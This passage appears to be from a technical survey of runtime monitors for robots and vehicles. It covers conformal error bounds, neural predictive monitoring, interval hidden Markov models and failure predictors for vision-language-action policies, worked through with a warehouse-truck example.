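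Robustness does not measure how severe a violation is, however, because it depends only on the single worst moment. A truck that spends four seconds at 0.4 metres gets the same −0.1 as one that is at 0.4 metres only for an instant. Mixing units causes another problem. The truck's original rule applied only while it was moving, so at every moment the truck must be stationary or have a gap of at least half a metre. The robustness of an "or" rule is the larger of the two margins. If "stationary" means slower than 0.05 m/s and the truck creeps along at 0.06 m/s with a gap of 0.2 metres, the margins are −0.01 m/s and −0.3 metres. The robustness is then −0.01, which makes a 30-centimetre breach look trivial. Engineers can avoid this by dividing each margin by an amount that matters for that quantity before combining them.

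### Neural predictive monitoring

Bortolussi and colleagues trained a small network to imitate an exact checking program, which works from a model of the machine and is usually too slow to run ten times a second. They used five simulated systems, including a helicopter, a set of water tanks and an artificial pancreas. For the pancreas, "unsafe" meant a glucose level of 3.9 mmol/L or lower. They sampled 20,000 states for each system (100,000 for the helicopter) and labelled each state by whether the system could reach an unsafe state from it within a set time. They used about 70% of the states to train the network and the rest as a calibration set.

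The network gives a likelihood for each of the two answers, "safe" and "unsafe". To find out how far to trust them, the monitor gives each answer an error score, which is one minus its likelihood, and compares that score with the scores of the correct answers in the calibration set. Leaving aside a small random term that breaks ties, the comparison is

p-value = (calibration scores at least as large + 1) / (calibration states + 1)

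A prediction's credibility is the p-value of the answer the network predicts, and its confidence is one minus the p-value of the other answer. The table shows the calculation for two invented states of the truck, using 999 calibration states.

| Likelihood of "safe" | Calibration scores above that of "safe" | Calibration scores above that of "unsafe" | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
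| 0.999 | 400 | 2 | 40.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.55 | 8 | 6 | 0.9% | 99.3% |

In the second state, the network is close to guessing, yet the confidence hardly falls, because an accurate network makes so few large errors on the calibration set that almost any alternative answer looks implausible. Credibility falls from 40% to below 1%, so it is a much better warning here. The monitor rejects an answer if either confidence or credibility is below a threshold. Bortolussi and colleagues set the threshold by fitting a simple classifier to the calibration states that the network got right and wrong.

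They tested the method on 10,000 new states from each of the five systems. The networks made about 208 errors in total, and the rejection rule caught all but two. But the rule also rejected between 3.5% and 9.9% of all answers, and most of the rejected answers were correct. At a rejection rate of 5%, the rule would reject 90 of the truck's 1,800 answers on every trip, and each time the truck would have to slow down or wait for a slower check.

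To reduce the rejections, Bortolussi and colleagues labelled more of the states for which the network's predictions were uncertain and retrained it. The errors fell to about 49, of which the monitor failed to reject one or two, and the rejection rates fell to between 0.5% and 2.7%. With the same number of extra states chosen at random, the rates were between 3.9% and 7.2%. An owner who can label only a few more states should therefore choose the ones that the monitor rejects.

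The rates on the truck could be quite different, because the test states came from the same artificial distribution as the training states, whereas a truck spends most of its day in easy situations in the middle of an aisle. The labels also describe the model's behavior, so if the model brakes better than the truck, the network will learn the model's shorter stopping distances.

### Hidden states and noisy observations

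The 2019 monitor also needed to know the machine's complete state, which few machines can measure. The truck, for example, has no sensor for the weight of its load, although the weight affects how fast it can stop. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, compared two ways to work from incomplete and noisy readings. Their end-to-end network predicts "safe" or "unsafe" directly from the recent readings. Their two-step version uses one network to reconstruct the hidden states from the readings and a second to classify them. On the truck, the first network might infer the weight of the load from how slowly the truck picks up speed. They finish by training the two networks together.

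The difference was largest for a pendulum balanced on a cart. Its state consists of an angle and a speed, but the monitor received only a noisy measurement related to its energy. The end-to-end network was right 96.3% of the time, and the monitor rejected 27% of its answers. The two-step version was right 98.4% of the time, with 10% rejected. Averaged over six simulated systems, the rejection rates were much closer, at about 11% for the end-to-end network and 9% for the two-step version. The two-step version has an advantage because it learns from the true states during training. A simulator provides these without extra work, but the truck's owner would have to weigh the loads to get them.

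Both versions assume that the present state fully determines the future. According to the 2023 tutorial by Cairoli and colleagues, estimating the state from noisy readings is still an open problem when several futures are possible, as when a person at the end of an aisle may or may not step out.

A monitor in service also receives its readings in sequence, which weakens the statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction, the method behind these p-values, assumes that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order, which isn't true of overlapping stretches of one run. In the 2021 study, the researchers cut 100 overlapping stretches from each simulated run and aimed for sets of answers that would contain the truth 95% of the time. The sets contained it between 93.4% and 95.9% of the time, but the monitors became less decisive on some systems, and both versions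 rejected more than 30% of the answers for the pendulum.

The average also does not show how the misses are distributed. A monitor scores 95% whether it is wrong on one check in twenty during every trip or on every check during one trip in twenty. The second case is far more dangerous because the truck gets no correct warning on those trips.

### An error bound from recorded runs

The method of Lindemann and colleagues works from recorded runs and a trajectory predictor instead of labelled states. The engineers choose a moment in the run, say ten seconds after the start. For each run in the calibration set, they forecast what comes after that moment, calculate the robustness of the forecast, and compare it with the robustness of what happened:

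error = forecast robustness − actual robustness

A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic. With K calibration runs there are K errors, which the engineers sort from smallest to largest. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the order. The chance that it is no larger than the pth smallest calibration error is therefore at least p/(K + 1). To make that chance at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate the engineers will accept, they choose

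p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With K = 200 and δ = 0.05, the calculation gives 190.95, so the bound is the 191st smallest error. Suppose that error is 0.2 metres for the truck. If the forecast robustness is 0.3 metres, the lower limit for the actual robustness is 0.1 metres, and the monitor raises no alarm. If the forecast is 0.15 metres, the limit is −0.05 metres, and the monitor raises an alarm.

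The bound holds at the chosen rate even if the predictor is poor, but a poor predictor produces large errors, which make the bound large and cause many false alarms. The method needs at least 19 runs for a failure rate of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer runs, p is larger than K, and no recorded error is large enough to serve as the bound. The bound is then infinite, and the monitor can never rule out a violation.

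Lindemann and colleagues call this the direct form because it bounds the robustness directly. Their indirect form first bounds the error in the machine's predicted state at every future step. To keep the failure rate for all these bounds together at δ, it allows each of the H steps a failure rate of only δ/H. The monitor then calculates the lowest robustness possible within the bounds. This is easy for a rule about distance from a fixed obstacle, because an error in the truck's predicted position can change the distance by at most the size of that error. If the forecast gap is 1.2 metres and the position bound is 0.3 metres, the worst-case gap is 0.9 metres.

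Splitting the failure rate makes the indirect form expensive in data. With δ = 0.05, the minimum numbers are as follows.

| Form | Failure rate per bound | Fewest calibration runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, any number of steps | 5% | 19 |
| Indirect, 50 steps (5 seconds on the truck) | 0.1% | 999 |
| Indirect, 200 steps | 0.025% | 3,999 |

The truck's owner has 1,000 complete traces. The indirect form would need 999 of them for calibration, leaving one to train the predictor. With the direct form, the owner could train on 700 and calibrate on 300, and the bound would be the 286th smallest error.

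The indirect form needs more data but gives more detail. It can show, for example, that the danger is three seconds ahead and comes from the rack on the left, which is useful to software that has to plan how to avoid it. The direct form gives a single number for the whole requirement. If the requirement changes, the direct form needs a new set of errors, which the engineers can calculate from the same recordings.

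### The F-16 and the simulated car

Lindemann and colleagues tried both forms on a detailed simulator of an F-16 fighter during a ground-avoidance manoeuvre. The requirement was to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps (two seconds). They trained a recurrent network on altitude data from 1,520 runs, used 5,680 more for calibration, and tested the monitor on another 100, each at 2.3 seconds into the run.

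For the direct form, the bound was the 5,397th smallest of the 5,680 calibration errors. The error stayed within this bound in 96 of the 100 test runs, against a target of 95%. For the indirect form, (5,680 + 1)(1 − 0.00025) rounds up to 5,680, so the bound at every step was the largest calibration error. As expected, this form gave lower estimates of the robustness. A single outlier run in the calibration set could have widened its bounds considerably, and using the second-largest error instead would have required at least 7,999 calibration runs.

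Neither form cleared a run that went on to violate the requirement, but a monitor that never clears any run would also score 100 out of 100. The score measures only missed alarms, and Lindemann and colleagues do not give a matching count of false alarms.

The second study used CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a car had to keep to its lane through a long left turn. It tested two controllers, one trained to imitate expert driving and one built around a learned safety function. Each had 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs. With only 200 calibration runs, the researchers used just the direct form, so the bound was the 191st smallest error.

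The car had to meet two requirements. After the first ten seconds, it had to stay within 2.25 metres of the lane's centre. If it strayed 1.25 metres or more from the centre, it also had to come back closer than that within five seconds and stay there for five seconds.

| Requirement | Controller | Test runs within the bound | Violations that the monitor cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | Imitation | 95 of 100 | 1 |
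| Stay in lane | Safety function | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Recover | Imitation | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Recover | Safety function | 92 of 100 | 2 |

The same predictors served both requirements, which is a practical advantage. However, both studies used simulators, where the test runs came from exactly the same conditions as the calibration runs. On a real road, somebody would have to show that the conditions match.

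### An average over runs

A result of 92 out of 100 is consistent with the 95% target, because the target is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, as well as over new runs. For a single calibration set of 200 runs, the true rate usually lies between about 92% and 98%. For a set of 5,680 runs, it usually lies between about 94.4% and 95.6%. The formula gives 95% for both sizes, but the true rate is likely to be closer to 95% with the larger set.

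The guarantee also applies only to all runs taken together, not to each type of run. The truck makes 9,000 trips a month, so at a failure rate of 5% the bound may fail on 450 of them. Only 60 trips have a heavy load on a wet floor. The bound could fail on all 60, and on 390 others, without breaking the guarantee. A monitor could therefore meet the 95% guarantee and never warn of a violation when the truck brakes in these conditions, even if that is the main danger in the warehouse.

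The guarantee also does not apply separately to the runs that the monitor clears. In their theorem, Lindemann and colleagues state that the requirement holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the forecast robustness is larger than the bound. However, they specify that their probabilities are unconditional, so the proof limits the share of all runs that the monitor clears and that then violate the requirement. Suppose the monitor clears 100 runs out of 1,000. With δ = 0.05, the limit allows 50 of the 1,000 runs to be cleared and then violate the requirement, which would be half of the cleared runs.

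Engineers can calibrate separately for each condition if they have the data. The owner's records contain 20 traces with a light load on a wet floor. If all 20 went into calibration, the bound for that condition would be the largest of their errors. The records contain no traces with a heavy load on a wet floor, so the bound there would be infinite and the truck would get an alarm at every check. The alarms would be a nuisance, but they would show that data is missing, which pooling the dry trips with the wet ones would hide.

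The tutorial by Cairoli and colleagues describes a similar correction for monitors that classify states as "safe" or "unsafe". If only 1% of states are unsafe, a method with an overall error rate of 5% could misclassify every unsafe state. The correction compares a possible "unsafe" label only with calibration states that were unsafe, so the error rate applies to that group separately. The owner couldn't use it yet, because none of the 1,000 traces contains a violation.

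Another improvement is to let the bound vary with the situation. A truck in an empty aisle is easier to predict than one among people, but the direct form gives both the same bound. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2023) trains a network to predict a low and a high value for the robustness, because the same state can lead to different futures. It then widens or narrows the range by a fixed amount calculated from the calibration set. A range entirely above zero means the system is probably safe, one entirely below zero means it probably isn't, and one that includes zero means the outcome is uncertain.

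For example, the network might predict a range of 0.2 to 0.9 metres for the truck. A correction of 0.15 widens this to between 0.05 and 1.05, so the truck can drive on. A correction of 0.3 would widen it to between −0.1 and 1.2, which includes negative values, so the result would be uncertain. In an empty aisle, the network's own range would be narrower, so the range after the same correction would be narrower too. The formal guarantee is still an average over states, but the range is more likely to be wide in the states that need a wide one.

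All of these corrections still assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs, at least within each group, so guarantees under changed conditions need further methods.

### One check or every check

The guarantee for the F-16 applied to one check, 2.3 seconds into the run, but the truck's monitor makes 1,800 checks on each trip. If each check gives a wrong bound on 5% of trips, and different checks fail on different trips, every trip could have at least one wrong bound.

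The owner could divide the 5% by 1,800, just as the indirect form divides it by the number of steps. The calibration set would then need at least 35,999 trips, which is four months of driving. The owner could use fewer trips by treating each trip as one case and recording its largest error at any check. With 200 calibration trips, the 191st smallest of these largest errors gives a bound that holds at every check on at least 95% of trips, on average over calibration sets. This bound will be wider because it has to cover the worst moment of each trip, which will cause more false alarms.

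*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses the second approach for robots. For each calibration run, the researchers find the largest deviation of the failure score from its usual value at that point in the run. They use these deviations to calculate an alarm threshold that changes during the run. They calibrate on successful runs only, so the method limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm but offers no guarantee about how many failures the monitor misses. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), which checks STL requirements from camera images, reports results separately for calibration at a random time and calibration over a whole episode. A figure of 90% or 95% is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of calibration it refers to.

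Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, construct prediction sets for data that arrive continuously. These sets keep the required coverage even if the analyst looks at the data before deciding when to stop. This guarantee would help an owner who keeps adding trips to the calibration set, but it does not by itself cover 1,800 related checks on one trip.

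*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) limits the running average of misses within one series, and shows that guaranteeing such a limit can require infinitely wide predictions at the start. A sudden change in conditions could cause a miss at any step, and a miss in any of the first 19 steps would put the average above 5%. A method that guarantees 5% under all circumstances must therefore, with high probability, make its first 19 predictions infinitely wide. On the truck, that would take up the first two seconds of a trip, which the owner could cover by starting slowly.

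### Interval hidden Markov models

A conformal bound can hold overall but fail in a rare condition. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses a model whose risk estimates are more cautious where data are scarce. A hidden Markov model describes a system as a set of states that the monitor cannot observe directly. It specifies how likely the system is to move from one state to another, and how likely each state is to produce each observation. The monitor uses the observations so far to estimate the probability of each hidden state. It then averages the states' risks of a violation within a set number of steps, weighted by those probabilities.

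An interval hidden Markov model gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. The monitor reports the highest risk under any ordinary hidden Markov model whose transition probabilities fall within these ranges.

Suppose the truck's wheels slip for a moment. The hidden state is whether the floor under the truck is slippery, which is true of between 1% and 4% of places. The wheels slip half the time on a slippery floor and 2% of the time on a dry one. The risk of breaking the half-metre rule in the next five seconds is 30% on a slippery floor and negligible on a dry one.

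| Share of slippery floor | Chance that this floor is slippery, given the slip | Risk of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0198) = 20% | 6% |
| 4% | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0192) = 51% | 15% |

The monitor reports 15%, which is above the alarm threshold of 10%, so the truck brakes. If the owner had assumed the lower share, the truck would have driven on.

Each range starts out very wide, for example from 0.01 to 0.99, and narrows as data arrive. In the simplest case the new lower limit is

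(n × old lower limit + k) / (n + N)

where N is the number of visits to a state, k is how many of them led to the transition in question, and n is the weight of the starting range. The upper limit follows the same rule. With n = 10, N = 90 and k = 9, the range becomes 0.091 to 0.189. With eleven times as many visits and the same proportion, 99 out of 990, it becomes roughly 0.099 to 0.109. Without any visits, it stays at 0.01 to 0.99.

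To use data efficiently, the learning program searches for observation sequences whose highest and lowest risks are far apart, then samples more runs from around the corresponding states. This sampling requires a simulator or a machine that engineers can put into a chosen state.

### Comparison with monitors that have no model

Skurka and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated problems with known probabilities, so they could compare each with a monitor that makes the best possible use of the observations. In one problem, a plane is landing while vehicles cross the runway. In another, a robot must avoid a second robot whose position it observes imperfectly. They also used a simple game of snakes and ladders as a check.

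On all but the largest problems, the interval monitors missed fewer violations than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, except in a version of snakes and ladders where the researchers withheld some of the state variables. Their false alarm rates on these problems stayed close to the ideal monitor's. A cautious monitor can miss fewer violations than the ideal one because it overstates the risk.

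Skurka and colleagues also trained two monitors without a model of the system, using as many samples as the interval models had needed. A standard regression did not match the ideal monitor's pattern of errors, and the 2021 neural monitor with conformal prediction was much less accurate. They acknowledge that the neural monitor was designed for systems whose present state determines their future, whereas these problems involve chance. They did not test the method of Lindemann and colleagues or the 2023 version that predicts a range, so the comparison does not show that models outperform conformal prediction in general. The comparison also favours the interval models because the problems are Markov models and the learner was given their states and possible transitions.

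The comparison with ordinary hidden Markov models, which use single probabilities instead of ranges, is more informative. In one version of the robot problem, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. Skurka and colleagues then built a problem with regions that the system very rarely enters. The ordinary model had too few examples of these regions to learn from and assigned a low risk to some highly dangerous situations. The interval model's ranges were still wide there, so it reported a high risk.

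For the truck, the estimated risk of carrying a heavy load on a wet floor would be high until someone collected data from such trips. This requires the model's state to include both load and floor condition. If the engineers leave out floor condition, the model will mix wet trips with dry ones and its predicted ranges will narrow around the mixture.

The formal guarantee of caution also holds only if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. The ranges converge on the true values as the data grow without limit, but they may exclude them at any earlier stage. In the example with 990 visits, the upper limit was 0.109. If the true probability were 0.11, 99 or fewer transitions would occur about one time in six, and the range would exclude the true value. The ranges narrow in inverse proportion to the number of visits, while sampling error shrinks only in inverse proportion to its square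 root. The owner could compensate by giving the starting range more weight, but the monitor would then stay cautious for longer and raise more false alarms.

Small models are fast enough for the truck, which has 100 milliseconds between records. In a robot problem with 2,161 states, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate and the neural monitor took 1.6. The number of states is the harder limit. In a runway problem with 10,760 states, every monitor was far from the ideal, and a problem with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. The truck could easily exceed that, since a hundred positions, ten speeds, two kinds of floor, two load weights and ten possible places for one person make 40,000 states.

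## Monitoring robots and vehicles controlled by neural networks

A camera can produce far more than 40,000 different inputs. Even at 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are 256^10,000 possible images, so no monitor can list them all and any set of traces can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

Robotics researchers call a network that turns camera images into movements a policy. The warehouse truck's steering network is one example. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models. They take camera images and a written instruction, such as "unfold the cloth", and produce a short sequence of future movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and the policy then produces a new one from new images.

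The half-metre rule is hard to check from images because another program has to estimate the distance, and it can be wrong. For a task such as folding a towel, it isn't clear which quantity a rule should use. Most monitors for robot policies therefore predict whether the robot will complete its task in the time allowed. This is different from predicting danger, since an arm can miss a cup without doing harm, and may still count as successful if it knocks over a glass on its way to the cup.

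The policy's own confidence is a poor predictor of failure. Some policies build each action from tokens, as a chatbot builds a sentence, and calculate a probability for each token. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failures in vision-language-action models, tested four confidence measures based on these probabilities on a real robot arm. On tasks the monitor had not seen, the measures scored between 0.46 and 0.54 at telling failed runs from successful ones, about the same as guessing.

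Other measures of uncertainty work better. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) estimates the uncertainty that comes from gaps in what a policy has learned. On nine held-out simulated tasks, its accuracy was 0.79, and it raised alarms on average 47% of the way through the time allowed. Setting the threshold required 20 runs of each task.

### What to give the monitor

Suppose low sun shines through the loading door and hides an abandoned pallet from the truck's camera. The steering network keeps driving the truck at 2 m/s. The monitor's inputs determine whether it can detect the problem.

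The camera images look unusual, so a monitor that receives them might raise an alarm, but it might also raise one when the aisle is empty. Images are available with any policy, even if its developer keeps the network secret.

Internal activations are the numbers a network calculates between its input and output. The policy computes them anyway, and they leave out much of the image detail that doesn't matter for driving. But if the glare has hidden the pallet, the activations may resemble those for an empty aisle. The monitor's developers also need access to the network and may have to retrain the monitor whenever the network changes.

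The proposed commands are only a few numbers that determine what the truck does next. Jerky or contradictory commands are a useful warning sign, but these are a steady 2 m/s.

An ultrasonic sensor that the steering network doesn't use would detect an object ahead despite the sun. However, it couldn't distinguish a pallet from a person or detect that the truck was carrying the wrong load.

### Reconstruction error on camera images

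SelfOracle (2020) monitored self-driving cars in a simulator, using autoencoders trained on images from normal driving. A large difference between a new image and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it suggested unfamiliar conditions. SelfOracle smoothed this error over time before comparing it with a threshold.

The average error over all pixels is a crude measure of danger. Suppose the warehouse lights dim and every pixel in the restored image is wrong by 10 shades. The average squared error is 100. If instead a pallet covers 0.5% of the image and its pixels are wrong by 100 shades, the average is 0.005 × 100² = 50, so the harmless dimming scores twice as high as the pallet. Bouman and Heskes also proved that autoencoders can restore abnormal data accurately. The newer monitors described below check more compact features or the policy's actions for warning signs.

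### Failure predictors on internal activations

The monitor in *SAFE* takes the activations from the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts them into actions, and combines them into one list of numbers. A small network turns this list into a value between 0 and 1. In the version that did best on the real robot, the failure score is the running total of these values. For example, ten checks at 0.1 give a score of 1. If the robot then drops a cup and the next two checks give 0.9 each, the score rises to 2.8. For training, people only have to label each run as a success or a failure, not mark when it went wrong.

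The researchers tested the monitor on a Franka robot arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and placing a lid on a pot. They collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task, 780 in total. They ran the experiment five times, each time keeping a different three tasks out of training. On familiar tasks, the monitor scored 0.87 and the best alternative scored 0.80. On unseen tasks, the best alternative scored 0.60 and the monitor scored 0.64, which is too low for stopping the robot automatically.

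In simulation, the average score fell only from 0.81 to 0.78 on unseen tasks. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied than the simulated ones, so their failures had less in common. They set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction on successful runs of familiar tasks, but the false alarm rate on unseen tasks exceeded the target on three of the five test sets.

Measuring lead time requires deciding when each failure happened, so the researchers asked people to mark the moment on video when they would have taken over. With two of the policies, the monitor often raised its alarm before that moment. In one simulated test, it flagged 40% of the failures just after the first step. An alarm this early may be a response to a difficult task or starting position rather than to a mistake.

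Run length can also make a monitor seem more accurate than it is. In one of the simulators, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues until time runs out. A monitor that only counted seconds would separate successful runs from failed ones perfectly, so the researchers compared runs of the same task over equal lengths of time.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, split the activations of a robot's neural network into separate features and link them to the robot's position, movement and surroundings. They also alter features to see how the robot's actions change. Unlike a single score, an alarm from their monitor describes the problem, using the meaningful features that contributed most. This could help an operator judge whether the alarm matters.

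### Detectors that need no recorded failures

The 780 runs included 390 failures. Failures are expensive to collect if they break things, and the next failure may be of a different kind from those collected. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs.

The best version of the monitor learns to transform features of the images and the robot's state into numbers that, for familiar observations, look like draws from a standard normal distribution. If there are 100 features, a familiar observation becomes 100 such numbers, and their squares add up to about 100. An unfamiliar observation doesn't fit this distribution, so its total might be 200. The monitor compares this total with a threshold that changes during the run.

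Xu and colleagues tested several such scores in simulation and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They used 2,000 test runs for the simulated tasks and 50 for the physical ones. They report balanced accuracy, which is

balanced accuracy = (share of failures caught + share of successes left alone) / 2

It averaged about 0.76 in simulation and 0.74 on the real robot. These averages use the best score in each setting, which an owner couldn't have known beforehand.

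False alarms were the main weakness. The researchers changed the test conditions by crumpling the towel and putting a blue spatula beside it, and by using a green towel instead of a white or grey one for the spill. With thresholds set under the original conditions, most methods did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. In the examples Xu and colleagues describe, the score rose when the gripper lost its hold or a fold failed, so the alarm can stop the robot from continuing but comes too late to prevent the mistake.

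*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor meant to distinguish harmless novelty from impending failure. It raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

One monitor measures unfamiliarity with a fixed network that has random weights and a second network trained to copy its output on successful runs. The copy is accurate for familiar observations and poor for others, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation. To measure uncertainty, the monitor runs the policy many times on the same observation and compares the proposed actions. If half of them steer left around a pillar and half steer right, they form two tight groups, and either choice may be fine. If they are scattered in all directions, the policy is uncertain.

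Two of the five test tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, used physical robots. Ten successful runs were enough for calibration on each of these two tasks. The table gives averages over all five tasks, with alarm time as a share of the time allowed.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
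| Both signals, strict threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

With the first rule, the truck's owner could expect the monitor to catch 2.7 of the three unsafe trips each day, but also to stop about 104 of the 297 safe ones. The formal limit on false alarms applies to the strict threshold but not the sensitive one. It also assumes that conditions stay the same, and the researchers deliberately changed them in some runs. Balanced accuracy was higher on the physical tasks (0.85 for the rope and 0.96 for the chair) than in simulation, where it ranged from 0.66 to 0.73.

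### Monitors that watch the proposed actions

Running the policy many times is slow. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, instead compare each action chunk with the previous one where the two overlap:

inconsistency = average of (old planned value − new planned value)²

Suppose the truck's network plans a speed of 2 m/s for the next four steps. After two steps, it makes a new plan. If the new plan gives 1.9 m/s for the old plan's two remaining steps, the inconsistency is 0.01. If it gives 1 m/s, the inconsistency is 1. The monitor combines this number with the overall size of the planned movements, because oversized corrections often precede failure.

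This monitor scored 0.74 on average on unseen simulated tasks, using only the first quarter of each run, while the one from *SAFE* scored 0.65. Huang and colleagues argue that internal activations mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a monitor trained on activations learns too much about the familiar scenes.

Huang and colleagues then moved their monitor from a simulated arm to a real humanoid robot with two unseen picking tasks. It was right in 11 of 24 runs, meaning that it stayed silent on a success or raised an alarm on a failure. The activation monitor was right in five. Random guessing would be right in about 12 runs, but they present the result as successful transfer.

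A consistency check alone also misses a policy that repeatedly makes the same mistake. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the example of a robot that stalls or drifts because its policy keeps producing the same output. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) therefore combines a consistency check with the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's current activations and those from its training data. The distance can reveal unfamiliar situations even when the actions look consistent, and it requires no recorded failures.

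### World models that forecast the result of an action

Just before a truck steers into a rack, the aisle ahead can look normal, and only the steering command shows that a collision is coming. A monitor can judge the command before the truck carries it out by using a world model, a network that predicts the result of a given action, either as future images or as a compact description of them.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) first trains a detector to score the danger in a camera image. The training target is zero throughout a successful run and rises steadily from zero to one over a failed run. A second network predicts what the image's features will be after the proposed actions, and the same detector scores that prediction too. The monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high.

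In four simulated settings with different policies, balanced accuracy averaged 0.80. On average, the alarm came 41% of the way through the run, counting missed failures as 100%. On a physical robot, balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. Without a monitor, the same policy completed these tasks 60%, 75% and 50% of the time.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the forecasts used the proposed actions by swapping in actions from another run of the same task. A combined measure of accuracy and earliness fell from 0.68 to 0.62, so the forecasts did use them. Forecasting improved the score only modestly, from 0.67 for the image detector alone to 0.70 for the full monitor. It also moved the average alarm from 45% to 33% of the way through the run, but some of that is expected because adding any second alarm can make the first one earlier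 and cannot delay it.

The study also retested older monitors. FIPER reached only 0.51 on folding cloth, although it had done well on folding rope in its developers' own test. The activation monitor reached 0.89 on stacking plates but 0.69 and 0.68 on the other two tasks. An owner should therefore expect to test several monitors on the actual job rather than choose the one that scored highest in a published comparison.

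Long tasks are harder to monitor because the meaning of an image depends on what the robot has already done. A cup on the table is normal before the robot lifts it but a sign of failure afterwards. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) feeds a sequence of forecasts from a world model into a second network that tracks the whole run. On simulated household tasks averaging 8,557 steps, it achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative.

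Zhang and colleagues also tested four policies on two physical robot arms, with four tasks in total. The monitor separated failures from successes with scores of 0.93, 0.87, 0.79 and 0.89. These scores use the highest danger value at any time in the run, so they don't measure lead time, and an alarm after a failure counts as much as one before it.

A monitor trained on one policy did not always work on another. A monitor trained on the policy π0.5 scored 0.94 on runs of a simpler policy, ACT, but one trained on ACT scored 0.56 on runs of π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes, for example by missing the first object, picking up the second and then returning for the first. ACT tends to fail after such a miss, so a monitor that has only seen ACT may treat the recovery as a failure. Similarly, if the truck's owner installs a better steering network, the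 old monitor might stop the truck when it is correcting its own errors.

### Shared failures of monitor and controller

Suppose the truck's steering network fails dangerously on 90 of its 9,000 trips in a month. A monitor that misses 10% of failures would miss nine. But if glare causes 50 of the 90 failures, and the monitor uses the same camera and misses 80% of those, it would miss 40 glare failures and four of the others, or 44 in total. A test without glare would not have revealed these additional misses.

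Tesla's Full Self-Driving supports this concern, because its visibility monitor failed in the same glare and dust that impaired its cameras. The robot studies also provide some support, because the activation monitor lost much of its accuracy on unseen tasks, where policies also tend to fail more often. *SAFE* puts typical success rates at 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on unseen ones.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing whether a monitor benefits from using features separate from the policy's. Their image detector uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, instead of the policy's activations. On the combined measure, it beat the activation monitors in three of four simulated settings and was slightly behind in the fourth. But the monitors also differed in other ways, and the detector still used the robot's cameras. One of the policies, OpenVLA, also has a version of DINOv2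 in its vision system, so the two networks may make some of the same mistakes.

A score of 0.87 on familiar tasks shows that the policy's activations often contain signs of failure even while it is doing the wrong thing. The monitor can detect these signs because it also learned from the policy's own failures, whereas the policy learned only from demonstrations of the task done well. A monitor can therefore be useful even if it shares the policy's features, but sharing them makes it least trustworthy in unfamiliar conditions, where the owner has no failures to train it on.

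A simple physical check can cover part of that gap. The truck could brake whenever an ultrasonic sensor reads less than 2.9 metres at 2 m/s, unless it is making a planned approach at lower speed. This rule needs no training data, and glare does not affect it. If the sensor misses 10% of the 44 remaining failures, regardless of their cause, about four are left. This assumes the sensor can detect every kind of obstacle involved. If neither the camera nor the sensor can detect an overhanging load, the truck will still not brake for it.

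Physical checks also cannot detect whether the robot is doing the right job. In *Body and Soul* (2026), the robot chose the wrong target in 24% of the failures analysed and lost track of the task's order or progress in 19%. A distance sensor would usually miss these failures. None of the robot studies above measured how many of the failures missed by a camera monitor would be caught by an independent sensor. To find out, the owner could run both on the same trips and use outside cameras to count the failures that neither detects.

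### The cost of running a large monitor

The truck keeps moving while the monitor calculates. Liu and colleagues timed several monitors on a data-centre graphics processor, using a policy that took 67 milliseconds per action chunk. The table lists the time each monitor added and the distance the truck travels in that time. STAC, an older monitor, compares many proposed action chunks from one moment with those from the next.

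| Monitor | Extra time | Truck at 2 m/s | Car at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | under 1 ms | under 2 mm | under 3 cm |
| Liu and colleagues, image detector | 10 ms | 2 cm | 27 cm |
| Liu and colleagues, forecast | 14 ms | 3 cm | 39 cm |
| STAC | 157 ms | 31 cm | 4.4 m |
| Römer and colleagues | 158 ms | 32 cm | 4.4 m |

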